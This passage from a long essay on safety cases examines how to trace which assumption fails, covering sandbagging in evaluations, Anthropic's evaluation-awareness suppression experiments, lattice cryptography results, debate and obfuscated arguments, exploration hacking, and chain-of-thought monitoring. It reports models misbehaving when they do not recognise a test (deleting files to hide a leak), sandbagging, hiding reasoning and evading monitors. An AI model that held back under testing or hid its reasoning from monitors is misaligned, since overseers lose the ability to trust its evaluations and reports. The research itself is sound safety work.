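Mayo instead proposes testing the background assumptions separately. When one set of measurements from the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight, physicists argued over whether to blame the theory or a distorted mirror in the telescope. Arthur Eddington's belief in Einstein's theory only made the sceptics among his colleagues more suspicious. The evidence that counted with them was a detailed analysis of the data, which implicated the mirror. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science to make a related argument that scientists can test auxiliary hypotheses and measure how well they have stood up.

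Mayo also distinguishes between having evidence that an assumption is false and merely lacking evidence that it is true. She thinks the Moon's motion alone justified only the weaker conclusion about friction. Similarly, a developer may be unable to rule out sandbagging even if it has no evidence that sandbagging happened.

### The same calculation for a chain of thought

A negative result can cast doubt on two assumptions about a model's written reasoning at once. The first is that the chain of thought reports every influence on the answer. If that were true, an observer could trust the reasoning as a full account. The second is that the model needs written steps to do hard tasks. This supports the more modest hope that a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing some of it down.

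Suppose a developer gives N a probability of 0.8 and considers it independent of F. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Researchers then slip a hint into a question and find that the model follows the hint without mentioning it. This is impossible if F is true, so F is false. The new probability of N depends on how likely the omission was if N is true and how likely it was if N is false.

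If the omission was equally likely either way, N stays at 0.8. But perhaps a model that can do hard tasks in its head is more inclined to leave things out. If F is false, say that the chance of the omission is 0.5 when N is true and 0.9 when N is false. Then

P(N | omission) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.58 ≈ 0.69.

N becomes less likely but is still probably true. A developer that had relied on both assumptions should drop the claims that needed F and hold the claims that needed N with somewhat less confidence. It should not treat the omission as a refutation of both assumptions, or leave N at 0.8 without asking whether the omission bears on it. Instead of guessing at 0.5 and 0.9, the developer can test N directly by giving the model hard tasks and not letting it write anything before it answers.

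### Finding the fault as an engineer would

Engineers have a similar problem when a circuit gives the wrong output and any of its components could be broken. Two 1987 papers, Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* and Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, describe how a computer could narrow down which components are broken. The method carries over to safety arguments if assumptions take the place of components.

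A conflict set is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true given the observations. Each surprising result produces at least one. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, so if all its members are false, every surprise is explained. It is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict set unexplained. Reiter proved that the minimal hitting sets are exactly the possible diagnoses, meaning explanations that reject no assumption unnecessarily.

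Three assumptions in the hacking example are that the model was trying (effort), that the simulated networks were no harder to break into than real ones (realism), and that the scoring program recorded successes correctly (scoring).

A customer uses the model to break into a real company's network, with the same model version and tools that the testers used. An engineer then reads the full logs of twenty of the forty tests and confirms that the model failed them. Scoring errors can't explain those twenty failures, so the conflict set is {effort, realism}.

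Next, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on worked examples so that it will try its best, and runs it on the other twenty simulated networks. The scoring program records twenty failures, but the same copy then breaks into the real network of a company that has agreed to the experiment. The fine-tuned copy's effort isn't in question, so the conflict set is {realism, scoring}.

There are two minimal hitting sets. One is {realism}, which belongs to both conflict sets and explains all the results by itself. The other is {effort, scoring}, which would mean that the original model held back in the original tests and the scoring program later missed the fine-tuned copy's successes. Effort alone is not enough because it doesn't explain the fine-tuned copy's failures.

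De Kleer and Williams add probabilities to this. Say that each assumption had a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. Five combinations of true and false assumptions fit both results:

| False assumptions | Probability beforehand | Probability now |
|---|---|---|
| Realism only | 0.081 | 74% |
| Effort and scoring | 0.009 | 8% |
| Effort and realism | 0.009 | 8% |
| Realism and scoring | 0.009 | 8% |
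| All three | 0.001 | 1% |

Altogether, there is a 92% chance that the realism assumption is false. The developer could test it, perhaps by hiring skilled hackers to attack the simulated networks, but can already predict the probable result. De Kleer and Williams recommend the test expected to leave the least uncertainty, measured as entropy, over the remaining combinations. The current entropy is 1.27 bits. A perfect test of scoring would remove 0.67 bits on average, compared with 0.41 for a perfect test of realism.

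Testing the scoring program also takes little work. An engineer can break into a few of the simulated networks by hand and check whether the program detects it. There is an 83% chance that the program works properly, in which case realism must be false, because the second conflict set leaves no other possibility. If the program is broken, effort and realism are almost equally likely to be the false assumption behind the original failures, and the developer should test one of them next.

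A safety argument is harder to diagnose than a circuit. An engineer usually has a wiring diagram and a complete list of parts, but a developer may fail to list an assumption, and the algorithm can't identify one that isn't listed. The conflict sets may also be wrong. The second set omits effort only because the developer trusts fine-tuning to make a model try. If a model could hold back even after fine-tuning, effort would belong in that set too, and {effort} alone would become a possible diagnosis.

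### An experiment on evaluation awareness

Behavioural tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Anthropic had reason to doubt this when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model acted deceptively only twice across about 52,000 prompts, drawn from scenarios that tempt a model to do things like blackmail an executive or sabotage a competitor's research. But the model was also much more likely than earlier models to remark that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness was partly responsible for the low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

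A well-behaved model and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the same scores. Anthropic could have discarded every trial where Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested, but that would help only if the model mentioned it every time it recognised a test. So the company tried to suppress the recognition itself to see whether the behaviour changed.

A model's internal activity at each point in a text is a long list of numbers, and certain directions in the space of such lists correspond roughly to concepts. Anthropic chose fourteen directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity into many simpler features, and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic had noticed that four of these ten became more active on tests of misbehaviour as training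 went on. It made the other four directions by comparing the model's activity on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

The researchers then pushed the model's activity the opposite way along one direction at a time while it responded to each prompt. Any strong interference might make a model misbehave, so they repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength.

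| Scenarios | Trials in which the model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | over 80% | 0% | between 0% and 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Chances to frame someone for a financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the artificial temptations, suppressing any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some also made it misbehave. The random features had a smaller effect on how often it mentioned tests and never caused misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time on these prompts without interference, and over 40% of the time on the research scenarios.

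In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but during a maintenance window the assistant could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal response didn't mention a test, which suggests that recognizing a test can affect the model's behavior even when its response doesn't mention one.

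The experiment isolates the assumption that good behaviour in a test doesn't depend on recognising the test, because it changes only the model's internal activity and keeps the scenarios and the standard for misbehaviour the same. Suppressing recognition should have brought back roughly Sonnet 4's rates if recognition fully explained the improvement over Sonnet 4, and changed nothing if recognition had no effect. The result was in between and varied between sets of scenarios. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for some of the improvement on certain tests but not all of it. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 supports this, since under suppression it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 did. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

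The conclusion assumes that the directions represent little besides recognition of a test. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might mix recognition with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing it would directly weaken the model's ethics. It considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The random features rule out that any push of that strength causes misbehaviour, but they can't rule out such a mixture. The model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when it misbehaves on its own, so the interference may have partly impaired its thinking.

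The percentages don't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. The 8–9% is the highest of fourteen results, so chance probably inflated it. But suppression may have left some recognition intact, which would make the measured effect too small. One or two extra cases in fifty trials, as in some of the research-sabotage results, could easily be due to chance.

One way to check the method is to use it on a model whose behaviour in and out of tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when somebody is evaluating them. If suppressing such a model's recognition that it is being evaluated brings out the behaviour its trainers know is there, the method becomes more credible for models like Sonnet 4.5.

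### Evaluation awareness in later models

Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model it also released in 2025, and declined to publish full results for the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Haiku 4.5 had often said that it recognised them, so the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind, as it explained in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The tests were many variations on three stories, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise the other variations even when it didn't say so.

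The company repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party digest, the model became more willing to cooperate with people trying to misuse it and to follow harmful instructions from the business deploying it. Suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Sonnet 4.5 had shown a similar pattern in longer simulated conversations, where suppression mostly made it go along with harmful requests rather than pursue its own goals. If the pattern is real, a model's recognition that it is being tested casts more doubt on tests of whether it refuses harmful requests than on tests of whether it schemes.

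By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity was largely enough to distinguish tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. This is somewhat reassuring about Sonnet 5, but a model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each, so developers can no longer defend behavioural tests by arguing that models don't recognise them.

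Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that it released in September, reports a search for thoughts that the model hadn't expressed. Researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In one long simulated conversation, the model gave sensible support to a user who had become dependent on it. The translations described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

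In other cases, the model internally represented its surroundings as fake and the request as a test of whether it would refuse, but it seemed to fail the test knowingly by complying. Sometimes it took an unauthorised action that it apparently saw as bait. Anthropic did not consider these cases signs of significant misalignment. They came mostly from an early snapshot, and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. The translations may also be inaccurate, and the researchers read the model's activity without altering it, so they could not measure how much recognising a test affected what the model did.

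These cases still cast doubt on the assumption, easy to make after Sonnet 4.5, that recognising a test can only make a model look better than it is. A model that believes nothing is real may see no reason to be careful. Anthropic tested for this too and found that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to take dangerous actions once persuaded that it was in a simulation. A model that recognises a test may therefore score either worse or better than its behaviour in real use would warrant.

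## How does this work when the safety claim is a theorem?

Anthropic's suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 targeted a single assumption but still left other explanations open. The fault is easier to find when the safety claim has been proved from stated premises. If the proof is valid, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. So if the conclusion is false of a real system, either a premise is false or the system differs from the one in the theorem.

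The proof itself could contain a mistake, but a program called a proof assistant can check every step. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended.

When a premise turns out to be false, the conclusion is no longer proven, but it may still be true. In Pollock's terms, the discovery undercuts the conclusion without rebutting it.

### Security reductions

Nobody has proved outright that the encryption people use online is secure. Cryptographers instead prove that breaking a scheme would solve some problem X that mathematicians have long failed to solve efficiently. Such a proof is called a security reduction, and it works as a recipe for turning any attack on the scheme into a method for solving X:

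(an efficient attack on the scheme exists) implies (an efficient method for solving X exists).

So if X is hard, the scheme is secure.

One such problem is learning with errors (LWE). Someone picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes equations about them, such as 3a + 5b = 9, where the two sides need only have the same remainder after division by some fixed number. If the equations were exact, anyone could recover the secret with the elimination method taught in school. But the right-hand side of each equation is off by a small random amount, and elimination adds and multiplies these errors until the result is useless.

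A reduction covers only the attacker that the theorem describes. In 2023, researchers found that some software for Kyber, the scheme that became the American encryption standard ML-KEM, took slightly longer to process some secret numbers than others. An attacker who timed it carefully could work out the secret. This flaw, known as KyberSlash, gave no reason to doubt that LWE is hard, because the attacker in the theorem cannot measure how long the software takes. Programmers fixed the software without changing the underlying mathematics.

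A premise can also fail while the scheme stays unbroken. In 2012, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved that ring-LWE, a more structured version of LWE, is hard if certain problems about ideal lattices are hard. (A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and an ideal lattice has extra algebraic symmetry.) A post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argues that ideal lattices have since been weakened so much that no expert would now recommend basing security on them. If that is right, the 2012 proof no longer gives much reason to trust ring-LWE. Ring-LWE could still be hard, because a method for solving problems about ideal lattices need not solve ring-LWE. But the remaining evidence for its hardness would be that people have tried to break it and failed.

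### An attack that needed extra information

SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line. Both start from the same elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Each secretly chooses an isogeny, a map to another curve that preserves this addition, and publishes the curve where the map ends. Finding the map from its starting and ending curves alone appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer.

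To compute a shared key, each person has to continue from the other's curve, and the curves alone don't contain enough information to do this. So each person also publishes where their secret map sends certain points. The security of SIDH therefore depended on the stronger assumption that finding the map is hard even for someone who knows where it sends those points.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed in July 2022 that this premise was false. They used the extra points and a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 to check guesses about the secret map, which let an attacker recover it piece by piece. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE, an encryption scheme built on SIDH, in about an hour on a single processor core. The American standards agency NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition weeks earlier.

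The attack also exploited the starting curve, which was unusually well understood. If that had been the real weakness, the designers could have fixed SIDH by starting from a random curve. But Damien Robert soon found an efficient attack that works from any starting curve, provided the attacker has the points, so the problem was that SIDH published them.

Related schemes that don't publish such points survived. In CSIDH, the two people can apply their secret maps in either order and reach the same curve, so they don't need to publish anything extra. In SQIsign, a signature scheme, the signer proves knowledge of a secret map without revealing what it does to such points. Its designers later used the mathematics behind the attack to make the scheme faster.

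Cryptographers could quickly tell which schemes the attack had broken because the two premises were already separate. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that the extra points weakened some variants of SIDH. The attack gave no evidence that the harder problem, which doesn't provide those points, is easy. But it also didn't prove that CSIDH and SQIsign are secure.

### The lattice results of November 2026

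Plain LWE needs large keys. A system of 256 equations in 256 unknowns has 65,536 coefficients. To save space, designers store only the first equation's 256 coefficients and generate the other equations from them. Each new equation shifts the previous one's coefficients one place to the right and moves the last coefficient to the front with its sign changed. For example, (3, 1, 4, 2) becomes (−2, 3, 1, 4).

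Cryptographers call this structure a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. Its degree, *n*, is the number of coefficients in a block. Module-LWE combines several blocks, and its rank, *k*, is the number of blocks. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA rely on module-LWE being hard.

Designers were betting that the structure saves space without helping an attacker. The most practical attacks ignored it, as Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains, and treated structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that does exploit the structure. It solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE. Leaving out smaller factors, the number of steps is

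*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this has the form *n*^(C log *n*) for a constant C, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. With logarithms to base 2, it comes to 2^(64C) steps at *n* = 256 and 2^(81C) at *n* = 512. So doubling *n* raises the exponent by about 27%, whereas for an attack that takes exponential time in *n* it would double the exponent.

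The standards are not broken, because C is very large at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. According to the panel, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. (By the formula above, C must be greater than about 16.) The best previously known attacks need far fewer than 2^1000 operations, and even those attacks are still far out of reach.

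The algorithm's advantage also grows with *n*, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising *k*. Raising *k* also increases the computation the new attack needs, which is exponential in a polynomial of *k*. This second argument doesn't cover FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme, whose two versions use degrees of 512 and 1,024. Ryan thinks FN-DSA is safe for now because those degrees are still far too small for the attack to be useful.

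The difference between *n* and *k* was easy to miss at first. Before the paper came out, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew little more than its title, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that ring-LWE and module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though generic LWE apparently had not been broken. He added an update after the paper appeared, which Tsai quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). Aaronson now thought the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the extra computation that a higher rank requires.

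Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack of any kind that runs on ordinary computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic's three other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic became somewhat less confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run. So the old claim that the structure gives a quantum attacker no real help is false for large *n*. The claim that nobody can break the standards at their current sizes still holds, but there is more doubt about how long it will last.

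CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It still recommends moving to them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises using the highest security level an application can support, and encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. In a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to break both schemes, so security needs only one of the two premises to be true. If each had an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that both were false would be 1%. In a safety case that needs every one of its assumptions, each added assumption is another way for the case to fail.

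On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organisations to speed up their move to those standards.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found other weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They say the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. They haven't published the details, so outsiders can't yet trace the fault as they could with SIDH.

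A narrower claim may be true but not very useful. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with a human researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature standard. CyberScoop reports that the attack exploits a hidden symmetry (a nontrivial automorphism) in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic said the attack doesn't extend to other NIST signature candidates or to lattice cryptography generally. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack lowers the estimated number of operations needed to break the middle of HAWK's three versions from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still too many to carry out. But restoring HAWK's original level of security would require doubling its key sizes, and Anthropic said HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

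### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

AI safety researchers have tried to prove similar theorems about debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue about the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who won. Training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

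Many versions of debate are recursive. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the opponent chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are good, that path should show who would win if they explored the whole tree.

The theory looked promising. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other, a judge with modest computing power can correctly answer any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems no computer could feasibly solve directly.

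In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater can make an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. In a standard example, *x* is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and a dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the square root of *x*, into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of *x*.

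Exactly one of the claims is false. The honest debater may know this, since there are quick tests for whether a number is prime that don't reveal its factors. But finding the false claim would mean narrowing down where a factor lies, and the example assumes that factoring *x* is too hard for both debaters. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. (In this case it could show the judge the quick test instead, but many real questions have no such shortcut.)

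The original theorem is still true. A debater with unlimited computing power would factor *x* and point to the false claim. Real debaters have limited computing power, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Barnes and Christiano broke the assumption that an honest debater has enough computing power to find the flaw in a bad argument.

### A guarantee with a stability condition

One repair is to stop requiring the honest debater to find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the two models different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover, with its limited computing power, cannot distinguish from correct ones, so the estimator doesn't have to identify which claim is false.

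In the example, the estimator could give each range a 0.999999 probability of containing no factor. The prover can't exploit the one estimate that is badly wrong, because it doesn't know which one that is. Obfuscation used to help the prover by hiding the flaw from its opponent, but now the prover can't find the flaw either.

The guarantee is about a computation M, which would explore every argument and counterargument and ask the judge about each. Nobody could afford to run M, and debate is meant to reach the same answer cheaply. Informally, the theorem is:

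*If M is stable, an honest debater can win with a strategy that needs computing power comparable to its opponent's.*

"Stable" means that small changes in the probabilities that go into M don't change its answer. "Comparable" means that the estimator may need polynomially more computing power than the prover. As with the lattice algorithm, such a bound describes how the required computing power grows, and the amount needed at a useful size could still be too high.

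The prime-number argument is not stable. If all million claims have probability 1, *x* is certainly prime. If each probability is lowered by one in a million and the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true falls to 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37. A conclusion that depends on whether most of a thousand claims are true is stable if about nine hundred of them are. Changing each probability by one in a million, or even one in a hundred, would not change that conclusion.

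So the new guarantee covers fewer questions than the old one but applies to debaters with realistic limits. Its usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't establish. To measure stability, researchers could start with questions small enough that they can run all of M, change the input probabilities slightly, and count how often the answer changes. They would then need a reason to expect large questions to be similarly stable.

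### Where the condition enters a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, put the guarantee to work in an imagined safety case. An AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research and worries that it might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The model works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

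1. Debate training has brought the model close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its policy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the company uses the model, because debate training continues.
4. The model can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate.

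Stability is part of the second claim, which Buhl and colleagues split in two. The first part is that the model's answers match those of a slightly perturbed version of M, which a proof about the debate protocol would support. The second part is that, for most tasks, every slightly perturbed version of M gives true answers. The developer needs the second part because training only gets close to an equilibrium, so debate reproduces M only roughly.

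For the second part, the developer has to show that exploring the whole tree of arguments leads to the truth, that the judges are reliable, and that M is stable. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support the stability claim, so they left its evidence box blank.

The gap may affect usefulness more than safety. In prover-estimator debate, an unstable question gets no answer, so instability by itself doesn't produce a false one. If most important research questions turned out to be unstable, the developer's system would be safe in this respect but would rarely help. Buhl and colleagues also suggest converting an unstable M into a stable one, but the developer would then have to show that the two give approximately the same answers.

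The safety case also depends on assumptions that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem shows that a good honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. A model might avoid trying arguments that it doesn't want training to reinforce. This is called exploration hacking, and Jang and colleagues later produced it on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call it the main obstacle to reaching a global equilibrium but admit that this is mostly a hunch, so they left that evidence box blank too. They don't know how to rule out exploration hacking.

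The judging could also fail in ways that stability can't fix. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that each part looks true by itself but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

Even the fourth claim, which is partly mathematical, depends on a premise that no theorem can establish. Let *ρ* be the most harm a single decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than *ρk*√*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. But this bound is useful only if *ρ* is small, which depends on how well the data centre is isolated and what the researchers do with the papers it sends out. Buhl and colleagues don't think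 anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

### Why tests are harder to diagnose

The developer in the invented hacking example had five assumptions and forty failed break-ins, but no theorem showing that these together implied the model was safe. The conclusion could therefore be false even if all five assumptions were true.

Suppose the five assumptions are true and the model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. It will fail all forty tests with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%. Customers who then used it against a thousand networks would get into about ten. A developer that checked its list after the first break-in would find all five assumptions true, because it had never written down its assumption that forty attempts were enough. Anyone trying to prove the safety claim from the five assumptions would have had to add this sixth one to complete the proof.

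## What was left of chain-of-thought evidence after models were found to omit reasons?

Developers who read a model's chain of thought for signs of danger have to assume that the text has some connection to the computation that produces the answer, because no theorem establishes one. Experiments in 2023 and 2025 showed that the text doesn't report every influence on the answer. They didn't refute the weaker assumption that models need written steps for hard tasks. Tests in 2025 supported that assumption, but by the end of 2026 it held for noticeably fewer tasks.

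### Hints that went unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues reported the best-known early experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from thirteen reasoning tasks and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some prompts began with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), and in others the user mentioned which answer they favoured. Cues like these lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models' reasoning almost never referred to them and usually contained a plausible argument for the wrong answer instead.

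Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt asked them to. By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answer, and Anthropic tested whether these models still omitted reasons. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), it asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 the same questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1's did so 39% of the time.

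Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it leaves out or misstates what determined the answer. All four models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But a single clear omission refutes the assumption that a chain of thought reports every influence on the answer.

### Which assumption failed

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications and reads the model's chains of thought to check that it ignores applicants' nationality. In ten thousand applications, the model never mentions nationality. The bank can't conclude that nationality made no difference, because a model can use information without mentioning it. To find out, the bank would have to change the nationality on some applications, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decisions change.

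Now suppose the bank is worried that the model will plan and carry out a complicated fraud. The hint experiments are much less informative about this. A model doesn't need to work anything out to use a hint that gives away the answer, so the experiments don't show that it could do something difficult without writing anything down.

There is also an independent reason to think it couldn't. Schulz (2025) explains in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that today's language models can do only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence for each token (a word or part of a word) they write. To reason for longer, a model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

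METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) by making the hints harder. It started from Anthropic's design but added hints the model could use only after working something out, such as the result of a calculation. Models often used the easy hints without mentioning them, but when a hint was too complicated to use without written steps, the steps almost always appeared in the chain of thought. METR concluded that a chain of thought can contain enough information for monitoring even if it omits some of what mattered.

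This is good evidence because the difficulty of the hint was the main thing that changed. But it is limited because the models had no particular reason to hide their working.

Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) put the distinction in general terms in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A chain of thought serves as computation if the model needs it to reach the answer, and as rationalization if the model could have reached the answer without it, in which case the text may be a justification made up afterwards. They found that models struggled to hide reasoning that served as computation, though enough training could teach them to do so. Dhoot later tested eleven models and saw the same contrast between simple hints and hints that require computation.

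Fazl Barez and colleagues were more sceptical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). A model computes many things in parallel, and a series of sentences can describe only some of them. Schulz cites their conclusion that nobody can treat the chain of thought as ground truth about what happens inside a model. That conclusion is right for the bank's question about nationality, and METR's experiment doesn't contradict it. It matters less for the question about fraud, since a monitor can stop a fraud after reading part of the plan. It is still a useful warning about METR's result, because finding the working in the text doesn't by itself prove that the model relied on it. A researcher could check by altering a written step and seeing whether the answer changes.

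In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers invest in reading chains of thought alongside their other safety methods. They also warned that monitorability might be fragile. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect properties such as misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

### A safety case that tolerates omissions

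Schulz turned the surviving assumption into the outline of a safety case in October 2025. It deals with one dangerous act at a time, and his example is a model copying itself out of its developer's servers. The developer has to establish two things:

1. The model can't do it without written reasoning.
2. If the model writes reasoning that would enable it to do it, the monitor will catch that reasoning.

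Together, these imply that the monitor will catch any successful attempt before the model completes it:

(the model succeeds) implies (it wrote enabling reasoning) implies (the monitor caught it).

The argument doesn't require the chain of thought to be complete, because an omission matters only if it removes something the monitor needed to see. The argument still holds if the model uses a hint without mentioning it, pads its reasoning with irrelevant remarks, or does easy sums without writing them out. It holds even if the model reasons silently about the dangerous task, as long as silent reasoning isn't enough to succeed.

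If neither statement is certain, the risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that the model can succeed without writing the necessary reasoning, and a 2% chance that it writes the reasoning and the monitor misses it. The chance of an undetected success is then at most 3%.

To test the first statement, the developer runs its usual tests of dangerous capabilities but prevents the model from reasoning in writing. Turning off the chain of thought is not enough, because the model may reason in its reply instead. The developer would then overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning, and might abandon a sound safety case. Underestimating the model is more dangerous, and could happen if the model sandbags. So the safety case still needs the assumption that failed in the invented hacking example, that the model is trying its best.

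To test the second statement, the developer tries to get the model to evade the monitor. Schulz sets a strict standard for a control argument. If any prompt enables the model to evade the monitor, the developer must assume the model can do so in use, because a widely used model will read all sorts of text, including research papers on evading monitors. The standard can be looser if the developer reads chains of thought only during testing, where the developer controls what the model sees.

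Schulz also limits the argument to routes to catastrophe that involve readable reasoning. The developer needs a separate safety case for any other route the model could take. The approach also depends on leading models continuing to reason in text, and Schulz set up prediction markets on this and other milestones.

### Reassuring results up to March 2026

The first broad measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In some, as in the hint experiments, researchers change something in the model's surroundings and see whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model. Others ask the monitor which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

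OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, as one would expect if the model works through the problem in the text. Two large reinforcement learning runs caused no meaningful decline in monitorability, although OpenAI warned that much larger runs might.

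In March 2026, OpenAI examined a more specific threat to the second statement in Schulz's safety case. A model that can choose what appears in its chain of thought might be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability, which it calls controllability, with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The score is the percentage of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

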